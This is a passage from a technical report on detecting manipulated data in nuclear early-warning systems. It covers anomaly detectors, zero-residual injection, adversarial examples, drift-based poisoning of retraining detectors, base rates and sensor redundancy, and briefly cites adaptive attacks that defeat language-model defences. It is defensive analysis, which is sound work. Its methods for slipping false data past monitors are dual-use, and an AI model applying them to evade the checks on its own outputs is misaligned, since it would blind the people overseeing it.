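| Test software sends simulated tracks to the live display | An unusual path from the test software to the display | Probably |
| Someone changes the filter's settings | A write to the settings file | Only if such changes are rare |
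| An intruder alters numbers inside the running fusion program | The usual reads and writes | Probably not |
| A faulty chip changes zeros to 2s | The usual messages | No |

The second row resembles the false alarm of November 1979. A provenance graph might have shown investigators the path they never found, but it would not have helped with the faulty chip of June 1980.

Even a computer with very regular activity sometimes does something new, such as when operators install updates, switch to backup equipment or run exercises. A large missile attack might also start programs that had never run outside an exercise, so the detector could raise a false alarm about tampering just when officers most needed to trust the computer. Including exercises in the training data would reduce this risk if they resembled a real attack closely enough.

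Kairos would also be slow for this purpose. It waits for a 15-minute window to end, and in tests it then took up to six minutes to process the busiest window. If tampering began as a missile was launched, the alarm could come after the president had decided what to do. Shortening the windows to five minutes made detection slightly less accurate. The method is much better suited to finding an intruder in the weeks before a crisis, when operators have time to investigate.

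An alarm from the detector during a crisis would give officers a reason to rely on direct sensor feeds instead of the suspect computer, but it would not show that the computer's warning was false. An adversary might even set off the detector to make officers doubt a real warning.

### Data that was false on arrival

A clean activity log is evidence that the computers handled the data as usual, but not that the data was true when it arrived. Kairos records file names and kinds of action, but not what the files contain. If an intruder at Fylingdales made the radar's computer report a nonexistent missile, one process in Colorado would receive the track, another would combine it with satellite data, and a third would send the result to a screen, leaving the same graph as the track of a real missile.

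The Soviet alarm of September 1983 would probably have left a clean log too, because the computers processed the satellite's misleading readings as designed. To catch this kind of error, a detector would have to compare the readings themselves with what the sensor normally reports, with the physics of a missile launch, or with readings from other sensors.

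## Can machine learning detect false sensor data?

A machine-learning detector gives each sensor reading an anomaly score, which should be high for false data and low for good data. Researchers have tested such detectors on radar messages, a military aircraft's data network and nuclear equipment, but there is no public test on early-warning data. The detectors often catch false data that conflicts with something the attacker left unchanged, but they cannot catch false data that agrees with everything else they receive, even with more training.

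### Four ways to score a reading

Suppose a radar reports a missile's altitude every second. A prediction detector forecasts the next altitude from the last few readings and uses the difference between the forecast and the reported altitude as the anomaly score. The forecast can come from the equations of motion or from a neural network trained on past tracks. Many researchers use a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from earlier readings forward to later ones.

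An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals. If engineers train it only on normal data, it becomes good at reconstructing normal combinations of altitude, speed and signal strength, but is usually worse with others. The reconstruction error is used as the anomaly score.

Change-point tests look for the moment when a signal's behaviour shifts. A classic version, the cumulative sum, adds up small excesses over time:

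*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *μ* − *k*)

Here *z*ₜ is the latest reading, *μ* is the normal average and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. If readings stay one unit above average and the allowance is half a unit, *S* grows by half a unit with each reading and reaches 5 after ten readings, even though no single reading looks alarming.

Other detectors compare sensor readings with each other. A radar can measure an object's speed from the change in frequency of its echo, and that speed should match the rate at which the measured distance changes. Engineers can derive such a relationship from physics, or a model can learn from past data which readings normally rise and fall together.

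### From score to alarm

A detector raises an alarm when a reading's score passes a threshold. Suppose it examines 1,000 readings, 100 of them false, and raises 90 alarms, 80 of them on false readings. Its recall, the share of false readings it catches, is 80 percent. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 80 out of 90, or 89 percent. It wrongly flags 10 of the 900 good readings, a false-positive rate of 1.1 percent. Precision would be much lower if false readings were rarer, as they presumably are in a real warning system.

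Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, or AUC, summarises the detector's performance in one number. Xiao and colleagues reported this same ranking score for activity-log detectors. Guessing scores 0.5, and a detector that always rates false readings as more suspicious than good ones scores 1. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to do the reverse.

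AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but operators have to choose a threshold. An experiment at Purdue University's small research reactor shows why that choice is difficult. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, hid an emergency shutdown by replacing some of the reactor's signals with a recording of steady operation. The table gives the percentage of seconds that their autoencoder labelled correctly.

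| Threshold | Normal data | One signal replayed | Six signals replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65 | 77 | 77 |
| 0.10 | 93 | 97 | 97 |
| 0.15 | 97 | 96 | 98 |
| 0.20 | 98 | 88 | 98 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 86 | 98 |

At a threshold of 0.20, the autoencoder scored 88 percent against a single replayed signal, but it was probably nearly useless for detecting one. Each recording lasted about 800 seconds, and only about 100 of those seconds contained replayed data. If the percentages cover whole recordings, as seems likely, a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 87.5 percent.

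Real operators would have to choose the threshold without examples of the attack. They could set it so that a fixed share of normal training data scores below it. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 85 percent for its neural networks and 95 percent for its statistical tests. If later normal data resembles the training data, a 95 percent threshold will flag about one good reading in 20, or about 144 false alarms a day with a reading every 30 seconds.

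### Tests on military data

*RadArnomaly* (Cohen, Levy and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing anomaly detection on a warning radar. Researchers from Ben-Gurion University and the Israeli radar maker ELTA collected 90,243 messages from four working radars. Each message described one detection of an object, including its location, its type and whether the radar system considered it hostile. The researchers combined an autoencoder, which checked whether the fields in a message were consistent with each other, with an LSTM, which predicted when the next message about the same object should arrive.

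The recordings contained no attacks, so the researchers simulated them. They changed one field throughout an object's track to a different value chosen at random, or deleted at least ten messages in a row. They trained the detector on three radars and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each radar. The results below are averages.

| Change to the messages | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
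| Object's type | 76% | 2.8% |
| Whether the object is hostile | 91% | 2.8% |
| Whether the system has raised an alert | 96% | 2.8% |
| Ten or more messages missing | 90% | 2.3% |

These are good results for a radar absent from the detector's training data. Speed would not be a problem, since an ordinary laptop processor could check 20,000 messages a second and a typical radar sends about 400 a minute. Curiously, the false-positive rate for changed fields rose to 9 percent when the researchers added the first tenth of the fourth radar's data to the training set.

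Cohen and colleagues did not falsify any positions, though, and positions matter most in early warning, because a false missile track or impact point consists of false positions. Their attacks were probably also easier to catch because the replacement values were random, whereas an intruder disguising a fighter could choose a label that suited its speed and height.

In *AnoMili* (2022), Levy, Maman and colleagues tested a detector on MIL-STD-1553, a data network standardised by the US Defense Department in 1973 and used in aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35. They built two test networks from real 1553 hardware and simulated six attacks, including a false aircraft location and an unauthorised command to reset the weapons system. When they trained and tested the message detector on the same network, it caught every malicious message without a false alarm. A model moved from one network to the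 other did almost as well, with precision of at least 98 percent.

The detector got a perfect score partly because messages on a 1553 network follow a fixed schedule that repeats several times a second, so an extra message stands out. It used eight features of each message, such as its sender, recipient, length and the time since the previous message, but not the data inside. It caught the false location mainly because the message had an unusual length. If the navigation system had sent a false location in a message of the usual length at the usual time, none of the eight features would have changed.

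Another part of AnoMili identifies each device by small variations in its voltage, with more than 99 percent accuracy. This physical test of authenticity could expose a radar that imitated the navigation system, but not a navigation system that sent false data under its own identity, as in the location attack.

### Tests on nuclear equipment

The Argonne and Purdue experiments did alter measurements. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, Blakely and colleagues used a test loop that circulates molten sodium, as some reactors do, but has no nuclear core. They took 30 days of data from 214 of the loop's nearly 12,000 sensor readings and control settings, then altered copies to imitate 15 kinds of attack at five levels of severity. They tested four detectors on every combination, for a total of 300 experiments.

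| Detector | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Change-point tests | 0.785 |
| LSTM prediction | 0.636 |
| Checks between sensors | 0.621 |
| Autoencoder | 0.580 |

Even the best detector would rank a randomly chosen false reading and a randomly chosen good one in the wrong order about one time in five. The autoencoder was only slightly better than guessing. The detectors' mean AUC was 0.643 against replayed old data and 0.592 against the hardest attack, which rounded the readings and added random noise.

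The rounding attack sometimes pushed the change-point detector's AUC below 0.5, which is worse than chance. Rounding a temperature of 23.47291 degrees to 23.5, for example, removed the tiny fluctuations of a real sensor. Because the detector measured change, it could score the false signal as less anomalous than the real one. A simple test for missing fluctuations might catch this, but someone would have to think to include it beforehand.

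The severity of an attack made surprisingly little difference to detection. Some attacks even became harder to detect as they became more severe, perhaps because the five severity levels were badly chosen. The team's longer report, *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (2025), reports 243 experiments and 12 kinds of attack but gives the same four averages, so the figures are best read as approximate. The researchers barely tuned the detectors and consider their results a lower bound, but they also did not tune the attacks to defeat the detectors, which would have lowered the scores.

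Blakely and colleagues also tried a check based on physics. They added five degrees to one temperature reading beside a heat exchanger, and a heat-transfer equation exposed the error. When they made two related temperatures drift together, the equation's result barely changed. They expected the drift to violate other physical relationships, and noticed that a heater had stayed on although the reported temperature was well above its target. But they had altered a recording, so the heater could not have responded. In a live attack, a controller that received the false temperature would have switched the heater off, so this clue would appear only if the attacker deceived the monitoring system and left the controller's data alone.

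The Purdue researchers used recordings from a real but very small reactor. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict the neutron count, a measure of the reactor's power, five seconds ahead. They then inserted data from real shutdowns into recordings of steady operation, so that the reactor appeared to have stopped while it was still running.

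When classifying each second separately, the detector was right only 66 to 77 percent of the time on these recordings. Averaging the prediction error over five seconds and over a minute, with an alarm if either average was too high, raised accuracy to 93 percent. Recall was about 81 percent, and fewer than 1 percent of seconds in normal operation caused a false alarm. The detector mostly missed the first seconds of an attack, before the false data differed much from the truth. That delay would be tolerable in early warning if it stayed at a few seconds.

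Simple rules also helped identify which signals were false. One rule compared the neutron count with a separate signal for how fast the count was changing. Every second that the detector flagged broke this rule when only the count was false, but none did when both signals were false. With five signals false, 94 percent of the flagged seconds broke another rule, which compared the positions of the control rods with signals showing whether the rods were moving. The researchers had left the movement signals true.

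Vasili and colleagues did the same in the replay experiment. They falsified up to six of nine signals and deliberately left the three rod-movement signals unchanged so that the autoencoder would have something to detect. If they had replayed all nine, the autoencoder would have received a genuine recording of normal operation, and only the joins and the repetition could have revealed the attack.

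The attacker did not adjust the false data to get past the detector in any of these experiments. Dahm and colleagues explicitly assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. The results therefore provide reasonable evidence about careless or poorly informed attackers, but little about an intelligence service that has studied the system.

### When all the sensors agree on something false

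A short piece of algebra shows how false data can escape a check between sensors completely. Engineers often describe a set of measurements as

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *x* is the true state of the object, such as its position, *H* describes how each sensor responds to that state, *e* is random error and *z* is the list of readings. Software finds the estimate *x̂* that fits the readings best, by least squares. It then calculates the residual, *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the part of the readings that the estimate cannot explain. A large residual suggests that at least one sensor is wrong.

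Now suppose an attacker adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is the error the attacker wants to cause. The new readings are *z* + *Hc* = *H*(*x* + *c*) + *e*, exactly what the sensors would have reported if the object had really been at *x* + *c*. The best estimate moves to *x̂* + *c*, and the residual becomes

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂* = *r*.

The estimate is wrong by *c*, but the residual has not changed at all.

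In one example, three sensors measure the same distance and respond equally, so the best estimate is the average of their readings. The true distance is 1,000 kilometres, and the attacker wants to raise the estimate by five kilometres.

| Readings shifted | Readings (km) | Estimate (km) | Residuals (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000.1; 999.9; 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 | 0.1; −0.1; 0.0 |
| First | 1,005.1; 999.9; 1,000.0 | 1,001.7 | 3.4; −1.8; −1.7 |
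| First and second | 1,005.1; 1,004.9; 1,000.0 | 1,003.3 | 1.8; 1.6; −3.3 |
| All three | 1,005.1; 1,004.9; 1,005.0 | 1,005.0 | 0.1; −0.1; 0.0 |

If an attacker shifts one of the three sensor readings, the change is easy to detect, and the false reading has the largest residual. Shifting two is also detectable, but the unaltered reading then has the largest residual, so software that discards the outlier would keep the two false readings. If the attacker shifts all three, the residuals are the same as they would be without an attack.

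If false readings are identical to those a real object would produce, no detector that examines only the readings, including a neural network, can tell them apart. It could flag the false missile only by also flagging a real one. Following the object over time makes the attacker's task harder, because the whole sequence of false positions has to form a possible flight. But an attacker who can calculate a realistic flight and alter every relevant reading can meet that requirement.

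"Zero-residual" attacks require a lot of knowledge and access. Blakely and colleagues describe them in their survey of threats and concede that they remain difficult to detect, but neither Argonne publication lists one among the attacks tested.

### What an honest sensor restores

The same algebra identifies which sensors are worth protecting. Let *H*ₚ be the rows of *H* that belong to sensors the attacker cannot alter. A hidden attack must leave those readings unchanged, so it needs an error *c* for which

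*H*ₚ*c* = 0.

If the protected sensors determine the whole state by themselves, the only solution is *c* = 0, and the attacker cannot hide any error. In the example, one protected distance sensor is enough, as long as the software can identify it. If the state also includes direction, protecting only a distance sensor still lets the attacker falsify the direction.

An infrared satellite can guard against false data about whether a missile has been launched, but it loses sight of most missiles once their engines burn out. An intruder who controlled every radar might then be able to move the predicted point of impact some distance without contradicting the satellite. The satellite would still prevent the intruder from inventing a large attack, provided that its data reached the officers by another route. Direct sensor feeds provided roughly this kind of check during the false alarm of November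 1979.

Real sensors also have random errors, which can hide small false changes to the data. A sensor that has not been tampered with but is accurate only to about a kilometre cannot reliably expose a shift of 200 metres. The protection is good enough if errors too small to detect would not change anyone's decision. An error of a kilometre hardly matters when officers want to know which country a missile is heading for, but it might matter when they are trying to intercept it.

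Operators can also make a sensor harder to imitate by watermarking, which means adding a secret, unpredictable signal and checking that the response contains it. Dahm and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Mo and Sinopoli that a standard residual test can become almost unable to detect replayed data in the long run. Watermarking improved the odds of detection but slightly worsened control of the system being controlled. A radar could vary its pulses at random so that recorded echoes would not match the current pulses. The method would not suit an infrared satellite, which only receives, and it would not stop an intruder who altered the radar's results after the check.

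### Small changes chosen to mislead a model

Hidden false data injection changes the estimate of where an object is. An attacker can also change the readings slightly in a way that makes a model misclassify them. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. In early warning, the target might be the software that filters out false tracks.

Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. For example, a model might multiply each of 100 features by a weight of 0.5 or −0.5 and add the results. Random errors of 0.02 in every feature would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.1. If someone chose the direction of each error to match the sign of its weight, errors of the same size would move the total by 100 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1. Testing the model with random noise would not reveal this weakness. Neural networks are more complicated but have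 the same problem.

A defender might hope to detect altered inputs and set them aside, even if classifying them correctly is too hard. Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) proved that this hope is mostly misplaced. Suppose a detector works so well that, for any change smaller than some distance *ε*, the system either rejects the altered track or classifies it correctly. Tramèr showed how to turn it into a classifier that gets every track right after any change smaller than *ε*/2:

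1. Take the altered track and search all the tracks within *ε*/2 of it for one that the detector accepts.
2. The search must succeed, because the original track is within that distance and the detector accepts unaltered tracks.
3. Any track it finds is within *ε* of the original, since *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε*. The detector has accepted it, so its classification must be correct.

The search would take too long to be practical, but the proof can be used to test claims about detectors. Nobody knows how to build very robust classifiers for most realistic tasks, so a claim to have built an equally robust detector is suspect. Tramèr applied this test to more than a dozen published detectors and found that most of the claimed results would, if true, imply classifiers far more robust than any then known. The most likely explanation is that the detectors' designers had tested them against weak attacks.

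More recent results support the same conclusion. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models, including some detectors, with attacks adapted to each. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, although the original tests of most of the defences had found almost no successful attacks. Language models are very different from missile-tracking systems, but the radar and reactor experiments also leave open whether their detectors would withstand attacks adapted to them.

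How far this applies to early warning depends on what the attacker can change. An intruder in a processing computer could adjust each number separately, but someone who builds a decoy cannot adjust its speed, brightness and path independently, because physics connects them. Keeping the model secret would also help the defender, though an attack designed against one model sometimes works on another trained for the same task.

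### Gradual drift or gradual attack

Sensors change with age and temperature, so a detector trained years ago may start to flag good data. In *AI Data Security*, NSA and its partner agencies say that gradual change usually indicates this kind of drift, while abrupt change may indicate that someone has tampered with the data. This is a sensible first guess, because most slow changes in sensors are probably innocent, but it is much less reliable against an attacker who has time to alter the data gradually.

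The danger is greatest if the detector keeps retraining on recent data. Suppose it compares each reading *z* with a baseline *b*, flags any reading more than a distance *τ* from the baseline, and adjusts the baseline after every reading it accepts:

new *b* = *b* + *α*(*z* − *b*).

An attacker who controls the readings can keep each one just inside the limit, and the baseline will follow. If *τ* is 100 metres and *α* is 0.01, the baseline moves by about a metre with each reading. After 5,000 readings it is off by five kilometres without triggering an alarm. At one reading an hour, this would take about seven months.

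Honest data limits the damage. If the attacker controls only a share *p* of the readings and the rest are accurate, the honest ones pull the baseline back, and it settles at an error of about

*pτ*/(1 − *p*).

The error is 25 metres when a fifth of the readings are false and reaches 100 metres, the detector's limit, when half are false. Beyond that point, the detector starts to reject the true readings as anomalies, and nothing keeps the baseline from drifting.

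In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector of unusual internet traffic that retrained every week. Adding a little more junk traffic each week trained it to overlook a later attack. Levy and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit frequent retraining, and cite a successful attack on detectors that recognise devices in cars by their voltage. Their own voltage detector still retrains after every signal it accepts, because they assume that conditions on an aircraft change gradually. They rely on a separate check at start-up to make sure that nobody has connected a malicious device, but this check would not expose malicious software in a device that belongs there.

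Abrupt change is also a poor sign of an attack. Blakely and colleagues note that maintenance and new control settings can resemble an attack, and a real missile launch would change sensor readings abruptly too. The Purdue detector rarely flagged real emergency shutdowns, even though the neutron count fell very quickly, because the control rods had also moved. A mismatch between related sensors was better evidence of an attack than the speed of a change.

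Even that evidence can mislead. The Argonne researchers propose treating a change as a genuine fault if it spreads consistently through all the related sensors, and otherwise as a possible attack. An attacker who could alter all the related readings would pass this test, for the algebraic reason already given.

Operators could handle drift more safely by comparing sensors with a reference that neither ages nor depends on recent data. They could keep an old version of the detector unchanged and investigate when its scores began to diverge from those of the retrained version. They would also need to screen new training data before using it. For a radar, they could use satellites whose orbits other instruments have measured. Comparing the radar's readings with those orbits would reveal a slow shift of five kilometres in all its readings long before the shift was complete. It would not reveal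 tampering if an intruder had altered the radar's software to change only the reported positions of objects on a missile's path.

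## How many of a detector's alarms would be real?

The laboratory tests measured how often detectors flagged false data and how often they flagged good data. An officer looking at a flag needs to know the detector's precision, the chance that a flag is right. If people rarely manipulate warning data, precision can be very low even with an excellent detector.

### Bayes' rule and rare events

Bayes' rule connects the two. Let *M* mean that someone has manipulated a reading and *F* mean that the detector flags it. Then

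P(*M* | *F*) = P(*F* | *M*) P(*M*) / [P(*F* | *M*) P(*M*) + P(*F* | not *M*) P(not *M*)].

Here P(*F* | *M*) is the detector's recall and P(*F* | not *M*) is its false-positive rate. P(*M*) is the base rate, the probability of manipulation before anyone sees the detector's output.

People tend to forget the base rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because the test wrongly flags about 100 healthy people for every sick person it finds.

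Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be right. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only 2 percent of its alarms would be right. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than to recognise intrusions, limits such a detector. The anomaly detectors with published results at the time had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high.

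Manipulations of a warning system's data would presumably be far rarer than two a day. Suppose one happens every ten years, and a detector checks the data once a second, catches 99 percent of manipulations, and wrongly flags one in every million checks of good data. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the detector would raise about 32 false flags a year and 0.099 correct ones. About 0.3 percent of its flags would be real.

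| Change to the example | False flags a year | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0.3% |
| Detector catches every manipulation | 32 | 0.3% |
| False-positive rate of one in 100 million | 0.3 | 24% |
| One manipulation a month | 32 | 27% |

Perfect recall would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. A false-positive rate 100 times lower would raise it a great deal, but even a rate of one in a million is far lower than any in the published tests. The detector that Cohen and colleagues tried on Israeli radar messages wrongly flagged up to 2.8 percent of good messages. At 400 messages a minute, that would be about 11 false flags a minute from a single radar.

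The figure of one manipulation in ten years is invented, because nobody outside the system knows the real one, and perhaps nobody inside does either. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* describes the same problem with attacks, for which there is so little evidence that the probabilities themselves are "fuzzy". This uncertainty matters because, as the last row of the table shows, a flag from the same detector deserves far more attention if officers have good reason to think that an adversary is at work that month.

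The absence of a flag adds little assurance. In the example, any second of data without a flag is almost certainly free of manipulation, but manipulation is so rare that this would be almost as certain without the detector.

### What the alert counts of 1979 and 1980 measure

Hart and Goldwater's report for the Senate is still the best public record of how often a warning system raises alerts. It counts the conferences that officers held to evaluate what the system reported.

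| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 | 0 |

Routine conferences rose from about four a day to about twelve, and the senators do not explain why. In the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) give a range of 43 to 255 display conferences a year between 1977 and 1983. That range fits the 78 conferences for 1979 but not the 1,544 routine ones, so it probably leaves out routine conferences.

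These counts do not give a false-positive rate. Many of the conferences concerned something real, either a physical event that the sensors had detected or a sensor that someone had moved or reconfigured, so officers expected odd readings. Some of the conferences on possible threats also concerned real missiles, such as those in the Soviet training launch of March 1980. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require the number of good readings that could have caused an alert, which the Senate report does not give. The routine counts also leave out messages garbled by faulty equipment, which NORAD had not been recording.

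The counts also cannot show how often the system would miss an attack, because no attack occurred. They do confirm that the base-rate problem occurs in practice. In 18 months, officers held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America, and none of those threats was an attack.

### Do operators stop listening?

There is little direct evidence on how people treat alarms that are nearly always false. Axelsson found no experiments on it in computer security, so he turned to research on the operators of nuclear power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. Those studies seemed to indicate that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm by the time half its alerts were false. This is one computer scientist's reading of other people's work, in workplaces where the stakes differ from NORAD's. Still, 99.7 percent of the alarms in the example are false, which would exceed the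 threshold even if the true figure were well above half.

Staff could easily investigate a flag every eleven or twelve days, but Axelsson worried that people who kept finding nothing would learn to ignore the alarm even though they had time to check it. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. An adversary who could set off a detector harmlessly might do so for months to get staff used to false alarms before doing any damage.

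False alarms do not always stop people from responding to later ones. On 6 June 1980, three days after a false alarm at NORAD, the same fault made missiles appear on warning screens again, and bomber crews again started their engines. Standing orders explain this response better than belief in the alarm does, because the duty officer had to alert the crews at any indication of attack. Such rules can keep people responding after they stop expecting alarms to be real, but they cannot make anyone think carefully about each one.

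### When the attack is the anomaly

Most users of anomaly detection can treat unusual data as bad, or at least safely set it aside. A bank can block an unusual card payment and telephone the customer. In early warning, the attack that the system exists to report would also be unusual. No sensor has ever recorded a large missile attack on the United States, so real records contain no examples for a detector to learn from.

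Bayes' rule shows what a flag is worth in that situation. Let *A* mean that the readings come from a real attack. After a flag, the odds of attack against manipulation are

P(*A* | *F*) / P(*M* | *F*) = [P(*A*) / P(*M*)] × [P(*F* | *A*) / P(*F* | *M*)].

If the detector flags 99 percent of manipulated readings and 99 percent of readings from an attack, the last factor is 1. A flag is then evidence that something unusual is happening, but it does not change the odds that the cause is manipulation rather than an attack.

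A detector is useful only to the extent that it flags forgeries without flagging real attacks. Engineers could train it on simulated attacks, which would help if a real attack resembled the simulations. Human judgement has the same weakness. In June 1980, officers dismissed the false data partly because it did not look like the attack they expected, but a real attack might also differ from what they expected.

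### Can a detector learn to recognise the unfamiliar?

Computer scientists call data from a source unlike the training data "out-of-distribution". *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) investigates when a detector trained only on normal data can recognise such data. The paper counts the task as learnable if, for every combination of normal and novel data under consideration, the detector's error approaches the lowest possible for its type as the amount of normal training data grows.

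If any combination is allowed, the task is impossible because normal and novel readings can overlap. Suppose 10 percent of normal readings and 30 percent of novel ones fall in the same range, and everything outside that range is easy to classify. Let *α* be the base rate, the share of all readings that are novel. A detector that accepts the shared range makes errors at a rate of 0.3*α*, and one that flags it makes errors at a rate of 0.1(1 − *α*). Flagging is better only if more than a quarter of all readings are novel. But the training data contains no novel readings, so the detector cannot learn *α* and cannot determine which choice makes fewer errors.

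The problem generally remains even when normal and novel data never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that in that case, detection with ordinary fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible readings is finite. A digital sensor technically meets that condition, but it usually has far too many possible readings for any training set to cover. An extended version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), includes similar impossibility results for AUC, the ranking score used in most detector tests.

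Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, slightly strengthened the earlier negative result and then found a more positive one. They let the detector be any rule and set no advance limit on how much training data it could use. Even then, a lack of overlap between normal and novel data was not enough to make detection learnable, because any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between the two.

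Detection is learnable if there is a guaranteed gap between normal and novel data. Suppose every novel speed reading differs from every normal one by more than 100 metres a second. The detector can then accept any reading within 100 metres a second of a normal training example and flag the rest. It will never accept a novel reading, and it will flag fewer normal ones as more examples fill in the normal range. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection is learnable without a gap if normal and novel data do not overlap and the probability density of either kind changes smoothly enough.

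A skilled forger tries to make false readings overlap with good ones, and the impossibility proof applies when they do. Data from a massive attack would probably be separated from peacetime data by a wide gap, so a detector of unfamiliar data may be most reliable at flagging such an attack, when discarding the data would be most dangerous. But the first track or two of an attack might look like a test launch and pass without a flag.

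Many practical detectors measure unfamiliarity only indirectly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes some that check whether a classifier is unsure which label to choose, and others that check whether an input's features are far from those in the training data. Either check can fail on a new kind of object. The researchers trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to pick out dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training hadn't required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Similarly, a filter trained to separate known missiles from sunlight could confidently label a new missile as sunlight.

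Another approach is to model how probable each reading is and flag the improbable ones, but this method can fail. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that several kinds of model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability density to pictures of house numbers than to their training data.

Better models may not solve this problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model would depend on hidden assumptions, because density changes with how engineers choose to express the data. For example, suppose the density of objects per kilometre of distance is 0.0002 at 100 kilometres and 0.0001 at 1,000. The farther object has the lower density, so it counts as more anomalous. On a logarithmic scale of distance, each density is multiplied by the distance itself,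 giving 0.02 and 0.1, so the nearer object now counts as more anomalous even though neither object has changed.

### Discarding, flagging or confirming

What a flag should trigger depends on the cost of each mistake and the time available.

| Response to a flagged report | If the report is good | If the report is false | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it | Officers lose a true warning and may never know | It misleads nobody | Almost none |
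| Show it with a flag | Officers may doubt a true warning | Officers may believe it anyway | As long as officers take to judge it |
| Ask for confirmation | The warning arrives late, or never if the second source is out of action | The second source exposes it, unless both share the fault | Seconds for a direct feed, minutes for another sensor |

In the worked example, the detector flags about 319 good checks for every manipulated one. Automatic discarding therefore makes sense only if believing one false reading would do more than 319 times as much harm as losing one good reading. On a quiet day that could well be true, since a new reading arrives a second later. It would not be true during a real attack if the detector kept flagging every reading and the computer kept discarding them.

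The harm from a false report also depends on what leaders would do with it. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) examines four policies for responding to an attack, including launching only after impact and launching on an assessment that an attack is coming. It argues that the choice should depend partly on how reliable the warning is. A convincing forgery is much less dangerous if the government would wait for impact before launching.

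Confirming an alarm with a second type of sensor takes time that may not be available. Barrett and colleagues assumed that officers need between one and six minutes on average to resolve an alert. They also compared the time left for a decision if one type of sensor is enough to start it ("launch on warning") with the time left if two types must agree ("launch under attack"). For the United States, their most likely values fall from about 20 minutes to 15 for a land-based missile, and from about three minutes to effectively zero for one launched from a submarine. These are modelling assumptions from older studies, and the figures for land-based missiles are longer than Blair's seven minutes, but the comparison still shows that the effect of waiting for a second sensor depends heavily on where the missile is launched from.

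*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every flag and ignoring them all. In early warning, the simplest such policy would be to wait for a second flag. If successive errors were independent, two false flags in consecutive seconds would occur about once in 30,000 years, while a manipulation lasting two seconds would cause a pair 98 percent of the time. Nearly every pair would then be real, which would nearly eliminate the base-rate problem.

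Errors tend to persist. Sunlight that causes a false flag now will probably cause another a second later. If half of all false flags were immediately followed by another, there would be about 16 false pairs a year, and only 0.6 percent of pairs would be real. Waiting helps if the next check brings new information. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which analyses whether an intelligence analyst should raise the alarm or wait, also distinguishes between independent and correlated signals.

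### What a second sensor adds

Agreement between different sensors brings newer information than a repeated check does. Suppose an infrared satellite and a radar each give a false indication in one check out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together in

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one check in a million. The price is a small loss of recall. If each sensor detects 99 percent of real missiles, both detect about 98 percent.

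Now suppose both sensors send their data through one processor, which produces a false attack in one check out of 10,000. The total is roughly

0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.000101.

The shared processor causes about 99 percent of the false alarms. Adding a third independent sensor would reduce the chance that all the sensors give a false alarm at once to one in a billion, but it would barely change the total number of false alarms. Making the processor ten times as reliable would cut that total by a factor of about nine. The faulty chip of June 1980 was in shared equipment of this kind.

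A shared cause of error makes the sensors more likely to be wrong together, just as a shared machine does. If the radar is wrong in a tenth of the cases where the satellite is wrong, perhaps because the same solar storm disturbs both, they are wrong together once in 10,000 checks instead of once in a million. Multiplying the error rates also works only for accidental errors. An adversary who deceives the satellite will try to deceive the radar at the same time, and the chance of success depends on the adversary's access and skill, not on how often either sensor fails by itself.

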